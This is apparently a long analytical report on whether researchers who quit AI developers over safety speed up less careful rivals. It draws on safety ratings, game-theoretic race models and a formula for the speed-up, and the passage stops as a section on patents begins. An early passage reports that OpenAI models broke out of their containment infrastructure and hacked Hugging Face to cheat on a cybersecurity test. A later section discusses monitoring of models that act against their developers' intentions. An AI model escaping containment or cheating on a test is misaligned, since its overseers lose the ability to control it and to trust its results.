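# Whether Safety-Motivated Resignations Speed Up Less Careful AI Developers

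## The argument and what it assumes

A safety-motivated resignation is one in which a person leaves an AI developer mainly because of how it handles risk, according to their own statement. Dismissals raise separate questions and are counted separately. Over the past few years, several researchers have resigned from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and have publicly warned about how those companies handle risk. These researchers take skills and unpublished knowledge with them. If a rival that takes fewer precautions gains that knowledge, the resignation could help the developer the researcher would least want to help.

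On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, referring to Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked until earlier that year. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that he described OpenAI's staff as not having taken in the stakes, and Anthropic's as understanding them well but feeling locked in a race. In The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of an interview with TIME, he said he left because progress was speeding up and was not under control. No single breakthrough had prompted his decision. The lack of control had become vivid to him after a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke out of the infrastructure meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company,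 to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

Coxon was milder about Anthropic's own conduct in conversation than on X. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would later do to its oversight. He therefore objected more to the race than to Anthropic's place in it, and someone with that objection would need a further reason to join another company in the same race.

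Coxon worked on pretraining rather than safety. Over three years, he had learned how both OpenAI and Anthropic handle this stage, in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. CTV News reported that he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two when he moved, and that he was now leaving the industry. He told TIME that he hoped to work on explaining to the public what a world with advanced AI would look like. Within one year, therefore, he took his knowledge of pretraining to a direct competitor and then, according to his stated plans, stopped making it available to any AI developer.

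### Five conditions

For a resignation to speed up a less careful developer, five things have to be true together:

1. The leaver holds useful know-how, meaning unpublished knowledge of what works and what fails in building models, some of it hard to write down.
2. The leaver joins another frontier developer, or founds one.
3. That developer is less careful than the one the leaver left.
4. It can put the knowledge to use.
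5. It would not have had the knowledge as soon otherwise.

The argument applies to a given resignation only if all five conditions hold: know-how, destination, care, use and timing. Suppose each has a 0.7 probability of holding once the ones before it hold (an invented figure, and probably a generous one). The probability that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which is roughly one resignation in six. The worry could still matter, because the harm also depends on how much time the rival gains. A 0.17 chance of a six-month gain is an expected gain of about one month, which some people would consider a lot.

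Coxon's departure from Anthropic meets the know-how condition easily and, on his stated plans, fails on destination. His earlier move from OpenAI meets both of those and fails on care, at least by his own judgment of the two companies. (Whether that earlier move was itself a safety-motivated resignation is unclear. Thinking the new employer more cautious is not the same as leaving the old one mainly for that reason.)

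The mechanism is not specific to AI. When a firm gains technical knowledge from the people it recruits, economists call this learning by hiring. It is one kind of knowledge spillover, a benefit that one firm gets from another's research without paying for it. In older industries, economists trace such gains through patent citations, the references in one patent to an earlier one. Anthropic is a spin-out, a company founded by people who left an existing firm in the same industry. Its founders quit OpenAI to form it in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). A non-compete agreement bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time, so the destination condition cannot be met while the agreement lasts.

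Pay at frontier developers suggests that they expect to gain a lot from a hire. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described the best researchers as extraordinarily scarce, with pay packages for the most elite reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. But such pay is weaker evidence that recruits bring valuable know-how than it seems, because companies may be paying for talent that would be worth as much if the recruit had never worked for a rival. Talent also helps the new employer, but a company can look for it in many places, while only a handful of people can explain why a competitor's last training run went wrong.

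The argument also assumes that the new employer can use what a departing researcher knows, which gets less attention than it deserves. Constant movement between laboratories has drawbacks because research programs depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A pretraining researcher who leaves without colleagues knows one part of a large project, and some of that knowledge may only make sense alongside the old employer's code, data and staff. The new employer also needs enough computing power to act on the researcher's advice.

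The movement of researchers between companies also affects how much sooner a less careful developer gains knowledge because of a resignation. The speed-up is the time between when the developer learns something from a person who quit over safety and when it would have learned it had that person stayed. If researchers already move among the leading companies for money, the developer might have learned the same thing from an ordinary recruit a quarter later. It might also have found the answer itself or read it in a paper. For much knowledge, the speed-up could therefore be short. Had Coxon stayed, his work would also have continued to speed up Anthropic. A resignation can therefore shrink a careful company's lead without speeding up any rival, and people who fear for that lead may be worrying about the loss of the researcher's work rather than about leaked knowledge.

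### What a safety researcher carries

Coxon's case makes the know-how condition look easier to meet than it usually is. TIME noted that many of the most prominent researchers to leave with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas he had worked on capabilities. Capabilities research is meant to make models more able, while safety research is meant to make them less dangerous and includes testing models for hazardous abilities, studying their inner workings (interpretability), and monitoring them for behavior nobody asked for.

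Safety work and capabilities work differ more in purpose than in technique. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a tester has to draw out its best performance, a skill called elicitation, and someone who can do that has learned something about getting more out of models in general. Training a model to behave well also uses mostly the same methods as any other training. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, described the field's current tools, in a post that Nolan quoted, as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". People who use these methods have to know a fair amount about how their company trains its models. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. To the extent that they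 are right, a technique that gets a model to follow instructions improves both its safety and its value as a product.

Still, a safety researcher is less likely than a pretraining researcher to know the choices of data, design and scale that go into a new model, and those are probably the secrets a competitor wants most. Some of what a safety researcher knows might even make a less careful employer more careful. People who resign can meet the know-how condition to different degrees, and their job titles are a poor guide to how fully they meet it.

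### Two worries that are easy to confuse

Many people inside the companies worry about what would follow if they left, but the worry they voice is mostly that less conscientious people would replace them, not that less careful developers would speed up. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma of his friends who do safety research at AI companies. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place"; if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton did not act on the argument for staying himself, and was about to join METR, an independent organization that assesses risks from AI systems.

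The replacement worry is about who fills the vacancy, so it would apply in full even to a researcher who left the field. The know-how worry is about where the researcher works next, and would apply even if the old employer hired someone more scrupulous. A researcher can fully address the know-how worry by leaving and then staying away from less careful developers, but this does nothing about replacement. Someone persuaded by the replacement worry has a reason to stay, whatever the alternatives. Formal models are more informative about replacement than conversation is, so the detail belongs with those models.

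A third belief, that competitors would be less responsible, is a premise of the know-how argument but not the whole argument. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff work on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Marks, speaking in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building partly from fear of "less responsible" competitors. This belief implies that developers differ in care and that it matters which of them is ahead. Someone who holds it could easily go on to argue that a colleague's resignation might give a less careful company the lead. Neither Marks nor Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, made that argument in the statements Nolan quoted.

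No prominent author appears to have defended the know-how argument in full. People hold parts of it, and the five-condition chain is a reconstruction of what they would have to claim if they combined those parts. Refuting the chain would therefore not refute any particular person's view, but the worry could still be correct without a prominent advocate. The argument would also be useful to an employer that wanted to keep its staff.

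The counter-claim, which some people advocate or at least act on, is that those who quit over safety either leave frontier development or choose a more careful employer. This contradicts the argument's assumptions about where they go or how careful their new employer is. Coxon has done both in turn, and Benton's move to METR is an example of the first. The second has some support from an OpenAI investor, quoted by Curi, who thinks AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to retain top research talent. That is one investor's opinion, but it implies that some of the most sought-after researchers prefer careful employers.

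Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, turned the first version into advice in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, 2026, and addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety efforts at the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said each American company claims that it must develop the technology first because it alone would deploy it morally, and he rejected that claim.

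He recommended non-profit work. Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had that month committed more than $200 million to it. A researcher who takes this advice breaks the argument's chain at the destination step, provided that LawZero and similar organizations do not become frontier developers themselves. If one did, the effect would depend on whether it was in fact more careful, which was once the question about Anthropic too. The advice also addresses the worry about know-how only if people follow both parts of it, and someone who is persuaded to leave but then joins a rival follows only the first.

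### Which developers are less careful

For the care condition, this report counts a frontier developer as less careful if published safety assessments rate it below the developer the person left. The fullest such assessment is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came mostly from public documents, along with a 35-question survey that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades by domain, each in the areas they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, and then averaged the domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

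| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Safety frameworks" are a company's published rules for identifying and limiting severe risks, and "existential safety" is its preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The wide gaps in the table are easier to trust than the narrow ones. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's company, are two points apart, while Anthropic and OpenAI are 0.38 apart, roughly one step on the letter scale (such as from a C to a C+). The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell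 whether the reviewers agreed on that smaller gap or differed widely. Some companies near the bottom are also not plausible routes for know-how to reach the frontier. The institute chose its list partly for regional balance, and kept DeepSeek although it had no model in the top ten at the time.

The rankings also changed between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. A researcher who left Meta for xAI would have joined a higher-ranked company in December but a lower-ranked one in July. The reviewers also found that the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared agreed danger thresholds.

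The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so a low grade may reflect secrecy rather than bad practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges having little information about safety culture, which departing employees know best. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) added two outside objections. The first is that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and its panel includes several prominent people who share that concern. The second comes from Mistral, the French company in last place, which complained that the method penalizes developers who release their models' weights for anyone to run and modify. Mistral said that open scrutiny is itself a safeguard. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but this is a fair point about what "careful" means.

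Other ratings provide some check on the order. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard maintained by Zach Stein-Perlman, put Anthropic first in July 2025 with 27% of the available marks, followed by Google DeepMind with 21%, OpenAI with 17%, Meta with 5% and xAI with 3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore swap places. Going by the scorecard's figures, this is partly because of how it weights its categories. Google DeepMind did better on planning and on boosting safety research, while OpenAI did better on sharing information about risks. Readers have questioned how much such numbers mean. Under the forum post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one asked why the site had so many numbers when its author did not feel great about them, and was told that they were "much better than nothing".

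Narrower measures are more precise but less relevant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers all twelve developers that had published such frameworks and explains every score so that others can repeat the exercise. But it grades documents, and a company can write a good framework and then ignore it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including under adversarial pressure. This index has the advantage of testing behavior, but it provides little evidence about whether the company would halt a training run that had begun to look dangerous.

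Ratings from the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch support a rough sorting of developers. Both put Anthropic first and place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well above Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. A move from the upper group to the lower meets the care condition on either rating. Whether a move between OpenAI and Google DeepMind meets it, in either direction, depends on which rating is used.

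The sorting shows only which developers are more careful than others, and whether that is enough may be the deepest disagreement about the condition. The highest grade in the table is a C+. Bengio wrote that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and Coxon condemned both of his employers. For anyone who shares that judgment, choosing the more careful employer is a poor defense. Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic took pretraining knowledge to a higher-graded developer, but the reviewers still gave that developer a D+ for its preparations for existential safety.

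## What formal models predict

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the mechanism behind the know-how argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated an invention as a piece of information, which costs a lot to discover and very little to pass on. The owner has trouble selling it, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. Using it in secret is also hard, because any productive use reveals part of it. Legal protection helps only partly, because it is hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Arrow also notes that "mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information."

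A developer cannot inspect a rival's account of a failed training run before paying for it, but it can hire someone who was there, relying on that person's reputation. The law can stop the recruit from bringing code or documents, but it is much less able to stop them from steering new colleagues away from an approach they remember failing.

Arrow worried that private firms would do too little research because they could not collect its full value, and he thought that information, once it existed, should ideally be free to everyone. On that view, a leak is good for society. The know-how argument relies on the same mechanism but counts the leak as harmful, because some recipients would use the information dangerously. Arrow also noted that an inventor may be worse placed than others to exploit a discovery, so know-how could be worth more to a rival than to the company that produced it. He did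 not estimate how much know-how one person carries.

Pakes and Nitzan's *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment* starts from Arrow's passage and works out both the best contracts for research staff and the conditions under which a scientist would leave to join or set up a rival. Offering higher pay does little to keep people like Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested. But a less careful developer may also find it hard to recruit such people with money.

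### A race between a leader and a laggard

Arrow's argument covers how knowledge spreads but not what competitors do afterward. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

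Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, and one unit of capability is the head start a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

The know-how argument matters most in the version where all the teams know one another's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage over the next team Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works. Standing aside is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever

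s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level that does not tempt the laggard to undercut it, or at 1 if the gap Δ is larger than the enmity e. The leader then always wins. The following example compares a wide gap with a narrow one when enmity is 0.8.

| | Wide gap (Δ = 0.6) | Narrow gap (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety (Δ/e) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
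| Laggard's payoff from undercutting | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Laggard's payoff from standing aside | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Probability of disaster | 25% | 75% |

Suppose know-how reaches the laggard and moves the race from the wide gap to the narrow one. If the leader kept its safety at 0.75, the laggard could now win with safety just under 0.55. Winning that way would be worth 0.55 to the laggard, against 0.15 for standing aside, so it would compete. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.25 to stay ahead. The probability of disaster triples, even though the leader's capability has not changed and the laggard still loses. The added risk comes entirely from the leader's lower safety, which is not how most people who worry about know-how reaching a careless company expect the harm to arise.

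No single recruit could plausibly close a gap by that much. For smaller transfers, each 0.01 the laggard gains lowers the leader's safety by 0.0125 when enmity is 0.8. If the gap is well above 0.8, a small transfer has no effect, because the leader can take complete precautions both before and after it.

In the model, a team's care also depends on its position in the race. All the teams have the same preferences, and the laggard takes fewer precautions only because it is behind. The model doesn't include companies that are careless by temperament, the kind that safety ratings try to identify. A researcher's move matters only if it changes the size of the lead, so a move from the laggard to the leader makes the race safer even if the leader has the worse rating. At present, the company with the highest rating is also roughly at the front of the race. Anthropic has the best grade in the AI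 Safety Index, and its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on a broad index of capability in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

A resignation from the leading team narrows the gap even if the person never works on AI again, because the leader is now slightly less capable. In this model, people who follow Bengio's advice would make the race no more dangerous if they left all the companies in proportion, but somewhat more dangerous if they came mostly from a careful leader. If someone who resigns founds a company, the extra competitor can also raise the danger, however scrupulous the founders are. With enmity and the maximum capability both set at 1, the average probability of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1) for n teams, or 67% for two teams and 75% for three. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a related 2026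 result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a fixed pool of resources shifts toward speed when an industry splits into more firms.

These results change a good deal when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a case that Armstrong and his co-authors also solved. With two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. A more capable team takes more precautions because it is more likely to win anyway. With enmity (e) at 0.8, a laggard whose capability rises from 0.45 to 0.9 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.5, while the leader, unaware of the change, keeps its safety the same. Know-how that a team gains without its rival noticing can therefore only make this race safer. The real industry lies somewhere between the two cases, because companies can see who hires whom and can test one another's released models, but cannot test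 the models that rivals keep in-house.

### Luck, and the option of slowing down

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where lead is its advantage after subtracting the effect of its precautions, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and 88% of the time when m = 10.

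As m grows without limit, the leader's safety converges on Armstrong's formula, the gap divided by enmity, so the two models agree about highly decisive races. They differ when luck matters more. Cutting precautions then adds little to the chance of winning, so both sides keep more of them, and as m approaches zero neither takes any risk. Know-how that narrows the gap should do less damage in such a race. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. Successive AI models look more like iteration, which supports the worry about resignations, although luck matters more for a laboratory betting on a new method.

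A person who changes employers brings techniques and also information, especially about how far ahead the old employer is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In their simulations with high enmity, open knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness was above about 6, and less dangerous below that. A recruit who reports that the old employer is a year ahead might therefore lead a lagging developer to compete less, while a report that the old employer is stuck could lead it to compete harder.

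They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. When the loser's tests carry risk too, each side benefits less from its own care, and overall safety falls. This is closer to the AI industry, where companies that trail the leader still release powerful models that can cause accidents. The change also accounts for the ordinary fear about a less careful developer, which Armstrong's model leaves out because the loser never builds anything.

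There is less agreement about how the size of the gap affects risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so know-how that helps it catch up would be dangerous. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that in an earlier version of that model, a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A laggard far behind a bitter enemy may have little to lose by taking risks.

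All of these models concern how much safety a competitor will give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In the model, each firm can at any moment choose a speed between a full pause and the maximum, while safety research advances at a constant rate below that maximum. Once the more advanced firm's capability overtakes safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is above 1, slowing down is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can be an equilibrium, depending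 on what each firm expects of the other.

In the pacing outcome, the follower runs at full speed until it draws level while the leader holds back, and then both advance together at the pace of safety research. Know-how that reaches the follower would help it catch up sooner, so the same transfer that makes the leader cut corners in Armstrong's model could help these firms slow down sooner. But if the follower would keep racing after it caught up, the leader does better to race on than to wait. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader earns 0.3448 (relative to its initial profit) by racing on and 0.3396 by letting the follower catch up first. They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone notices. By that logic, someone who changes employers and describes the old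 company's unreleased capabilities would make a pact easier to police.

The models therefore support the direction of the effect less firmly than the know-how argument requires. Their support is strongest where capabilities are visible, small leads decide the race and nobody expects a rival to show restraint. Many people inside the companies would say this describes their industry, and Coxon's complaint about being locked in a race assumes something similar. None of the models has a variable for an employee who moves to a rival, so none gives the size of the effect.

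### How many days one resignation might add

A rough estimate of the direct effect needs only multiplication:

speed-up in days = (p − p₀) × g × k × (1 − r)

- p is the probability that the person who resigns joins a less careful developer.
- p₀ is the probability that the same person would have made that move anyway, without resigning over safety.
- g is that developer's lag behind the leaders, in days.
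- k is the share of the lag that the person's know-how closes.
- r is the share of that gain that the developer would have made in any case, through its own research, published papers or other recruits.

Of the five conditions, destination and care determine p, know-how and use determine k, and r and p₀ cover timing.

Only g has a direct public measurement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of the research group Epoch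 AI used a different index and estimated an average lag of about four months for the first part of 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Releasing open weights is a poor measure of carelessness, and neither Moonshot nor Amazon is among the nine companies that the AI Safety Index graded. Data from Epoch AI allow a similar calculation for two graded companies, Meta and xAI. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, 62 days after models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed its score. That lag is approximate because the scores' margins of error span several points. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with a score of 147.4, about the same as the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, so xAI's lag at that time was about zero. The formula gives no speed-up when the lag, g, is zero. This is misleading because the formula measures only catching up, and a less careful developer that has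 already caught up could use a recruit's knowledge to move ahead.

A lag of 180 days, close to Ergo's, is therefore toward the high end. In the table below, the lags come from measurements and the other inputs are illustrative.

| Case | p | p₀ | g | k | r | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0 | 180 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.09 days |
| High | 0.3 | 0 | 180 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 days |
| High, with Kimi's lag | 0.3 | 0 | 93 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 days |
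| Resigning makes the move less likely | 0.05 | 0.15 | 180 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 days |

The gain is about two hours in the low case and thirty times that in the high case, and nobody could rule out either from first principles. Both are far below the six-month gain used as an example with the five conditions, because a gain that large would require one person to close Ergo's entire lag with knowledge the company would not otherwise have gained.

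The last row matters most for the dispute. Researchers also move between companies for money, for interesting work or to follow a friend, and some of those moves take them to less careful developers. If resigning over safety makes such a move less likely than it would have been, p is below p₀ and the resignation slows the less careful developer down. The counter-claim that these people choose careful employers or leave the field is a claim that p is small. For it to hold, p only has to be below p₀. This is easier to satisfy than p being zero, but harder to check, because p₀ describes something that did not happen and records of where people went can only be used to estimate p.

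The product also applies the same k to both possible moves, although someone who stays for two more years and then leaves for a higher salary would bring fresher knowledge. Suppose that both moves have a probability of 0.1, but that the person who resigned over safety has been away from the work and could close only 2% of the lag, against 10% for the later mover. With the other inputs unchanged, the resignation then slows less careful developers by 0.7 days. The people whom rivals recruit are also unlikely to be typical. If a twentieth of those who resign join less careful developers, but they are the ones with the most to offer, k should describe them and not the average leaver. Raising k from 0.02 to 0.1 for this reason raises the speed-up in the low case from 0.09 to 0.45 days.

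Soviet atomic espionage gives a rough ceiling for k. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite an estimate that it probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years after the United States, so without the spying the lag would have been five or six years, and the spying closed between a fifth and a third of it. A single researcher who carries only memories would presumably close much less than a state deliberately stealing secrets, so a k of 0.1 looks generous. Studies of engineers who changed firms are better evidence of what an ordinary hire brings.

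How much a lagging developer gains from learning a rival's methods also depends on why it is behind. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. To the extent that a Chinese developer is behind because it has fewer chips, knowing how a rival trains its models will not close the gap, although a method that saves computing power would be more useful in China than anywhere else.

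Multiplying the effect of one resignation by the number of resignations usually overstates the total. At 2.7 days each, that method would give 54 days for twenty resignations, more than half of Kimi's lag. But two people from the same team know many of the same things, so the second recruit mostly repeats what the first contributed, and r rises with each arrival. Even if their knowledge did not overlap, each could close only part of the lag the others had left, so ten recruits who each closed 10% of the remaining lag would together close 65% of the original lag. Recruits might also spread out over several developers, each of which would gain only a little. The important exception is people who leave together and stay together, because they may be able to rebuild something that none of them could have rebuilt alone, and so add more as a team than they would separately.

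How much 2.7 days matters depends on how the gap affects the risk of disaster. Suppose that the wide gap of 0.6 in Armstrong's model corresponds to a lag of 180 days, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to the lag. This is a crude assumption, since nobody knows how to convert days into the model's units. An expected gain of 2.7 days would then narrow the gap by 0.009 and raise the expected probability of disaster from 25% to about 26.1%. Someone who believed those numbers would have to take a single resignation seriously. In the low case, the increase is about 0.04 percentage points.

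One further effect is missing from the formula because it does not require anyone to change employers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. The warning prompts defenders to act, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. Suppose that accelerating has a downside of 6 for the rival, including the added risk to itself, and a benefit of 10 if the laboratory really is ahead or 2 if it is not. The rival then speeds up if it thinks the laboratory is more likely than not to be ahead. Ding found that the laboratories with the most to lose from pursuit stay silent more often, so a rational rival treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than it otherwise would.

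Someone who resigns and warns the public does not share the company's reasons for silence, so a rival might infer more from that person's warning than from the company's own, at least if the warning is specific. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at two of the leading companies, said that progress was speeding up. It would be odd to conclude that he should have kept quiet. In Ding's model, a laboratory that gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident warns only when the expected protection outweighs the added danger from rivals' pursuit. Many who resign would say that they too are motivated by reducing the risk of an accident.

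### The company left behind

A resignation also slows the company that the person leaves. If a developer has a thousand equally productive researchers, an empty post slows its progress by a thousandth, or 0.09 days over a three-month search. If the replacement is 90% as productive, the company loses about another 0.03 days over the rest of the year. With these invented numbers, the old employer's loss is about as large as the low estimate of a less careful developer's gain. Both narrow a leader's advantage, but the old employer's loss is much more certain because it occurs wherever the person goes next.

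A replacement makes up more of the lost work when there are more strong candidates for the job. For an ordinary post at a famous company, the next candidate may be nearly as good. The pay that Curi reported for top researchers suggests that few people are qualified for the most senior research work. Few applicants could match what Coxon knew about pretraining, for example. Later evidence from sudden departures in other fields shows how much the remaining colleagues lose.

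Benton's friends had a different worry, that a replacement could do all of the leaver's work but care less about where it leads. One forum user, replying to a call for researchers to quit, argued that when a marginal worker leaves, the replacement is slightly less competent and much less aware of risk, so almost nothing changes except the culture. The user added that if some of the worried researchers quit and everyone else stayed, AI would slow down by 1% and the field would lose 10% of its awareness of risk.

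If 100 of the 1,000 people worried about severe risks leave a workforce of 10,000, the workforce shrinks by 1% and the worried group by 10%. But measuring the loss of awareness by headcount assumes that each worried person contributes equally, whether or not anyone listens. A public resignation can also make those who remain more worried, as Coxon's may have done at Anthropic, where the company's alignment lead endorsed his warning. People who quit can also keep working on the problem, so a fair comparison weighs what someone can achieve inside the company against what the same effort could achieve outside, in research, public argument or work on new laws. Which is larger probably depends on how open the company's leaders still are to persuasion.

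Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gave a reason to think that a handful of insiders could matter even where leaders are not receptive to their concerns. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagined a developer that is in a hurry and does not take seriously the risk that its models might act against its intentions, though about ten of its employees do. They have little influence and a small budget, and the company will tolerate only precautions that are inexpensive and unobtrusive. They might still set up some monitoring or collect evidence that a model is misbehaving, and outsiders can help by working out which of these inexpensive measures are worth having. On this picture, each departure matters more when there are few worried employees, so losing one of ten could end a project, while losing one of several hundred would change little.

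Armstrong's model offers some support for this emphasis on measures that sacrifice little capability. In the model, insiders who persuade a leader to raise its safety slightly above Δ/e increase the risk, because the laggard then wins with fewer precautions. In the narrow-gap example, a leader that raised its safety from 0.25 to 0.4 would lose to a laggard with safety just under 0.2. A leader that raised it to 0.75 would lower the probability of disaster from 75% to about 45%, but only by losing the race, which few companies would accept. Insiders who reduce the capability that precautions sacrifice lower the risk without making the leader lose its lead. If a given level of safety reduced every team's capability by 20% less than before, the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.31 in the narrow-gap example and from 0.75 to 0.94 in the wide-gap example. People outside the companies can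 invent such precautions too, but someone inside has to install them.

Critics of staying reply that insiders mainly help the company release products. Their favorite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Its inventors presented it as a contribution to safety, but it also made chatbots far more useful, which intensified the race. Bengio complained more mildly about safety work that helps companies get to the next model. Defenders of staying accept the example but regard such overlap between safety and capabilities as normal, so they expect a researcher who refuses to help with capabilities at all to contribute little to safety. The underlying disagreement is over whether time or alignment research is scarcer. Critics would give up some alignment research to gain time, while defenders doubt that quitting would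 gain enough time to be worth it.

Shlegeris's picture also complicates the know-how argument. He describes a less careful developer, and someone has to be one of the ten people there. If a researcher leaves a careful company to become one of them, the formula counts only the days the new employer gains, even though that researcher might install the only monitoring it has. Much depends on the job, because a recruit assigned to pretraining brings the know-how but gets little chance to make anything safer.

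## Studies that follow engineers from one employer to the next

The hardest input to guess in the speed-up formula is k, the share of a rival's lag that one person's know-how closes. Economists and management researchers have spent more than 25 years studying how much a firm learns from an engineer it recruits from another firm, which is a closely related question. Much of their evidence comes from semiconductors and other industries that patent heavily, because patents record who invented what, for which company and when. More recent studies use employment records, which cover AI workers directly but show where people worked rather than what they knew.

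### Tracing knowledge through patents

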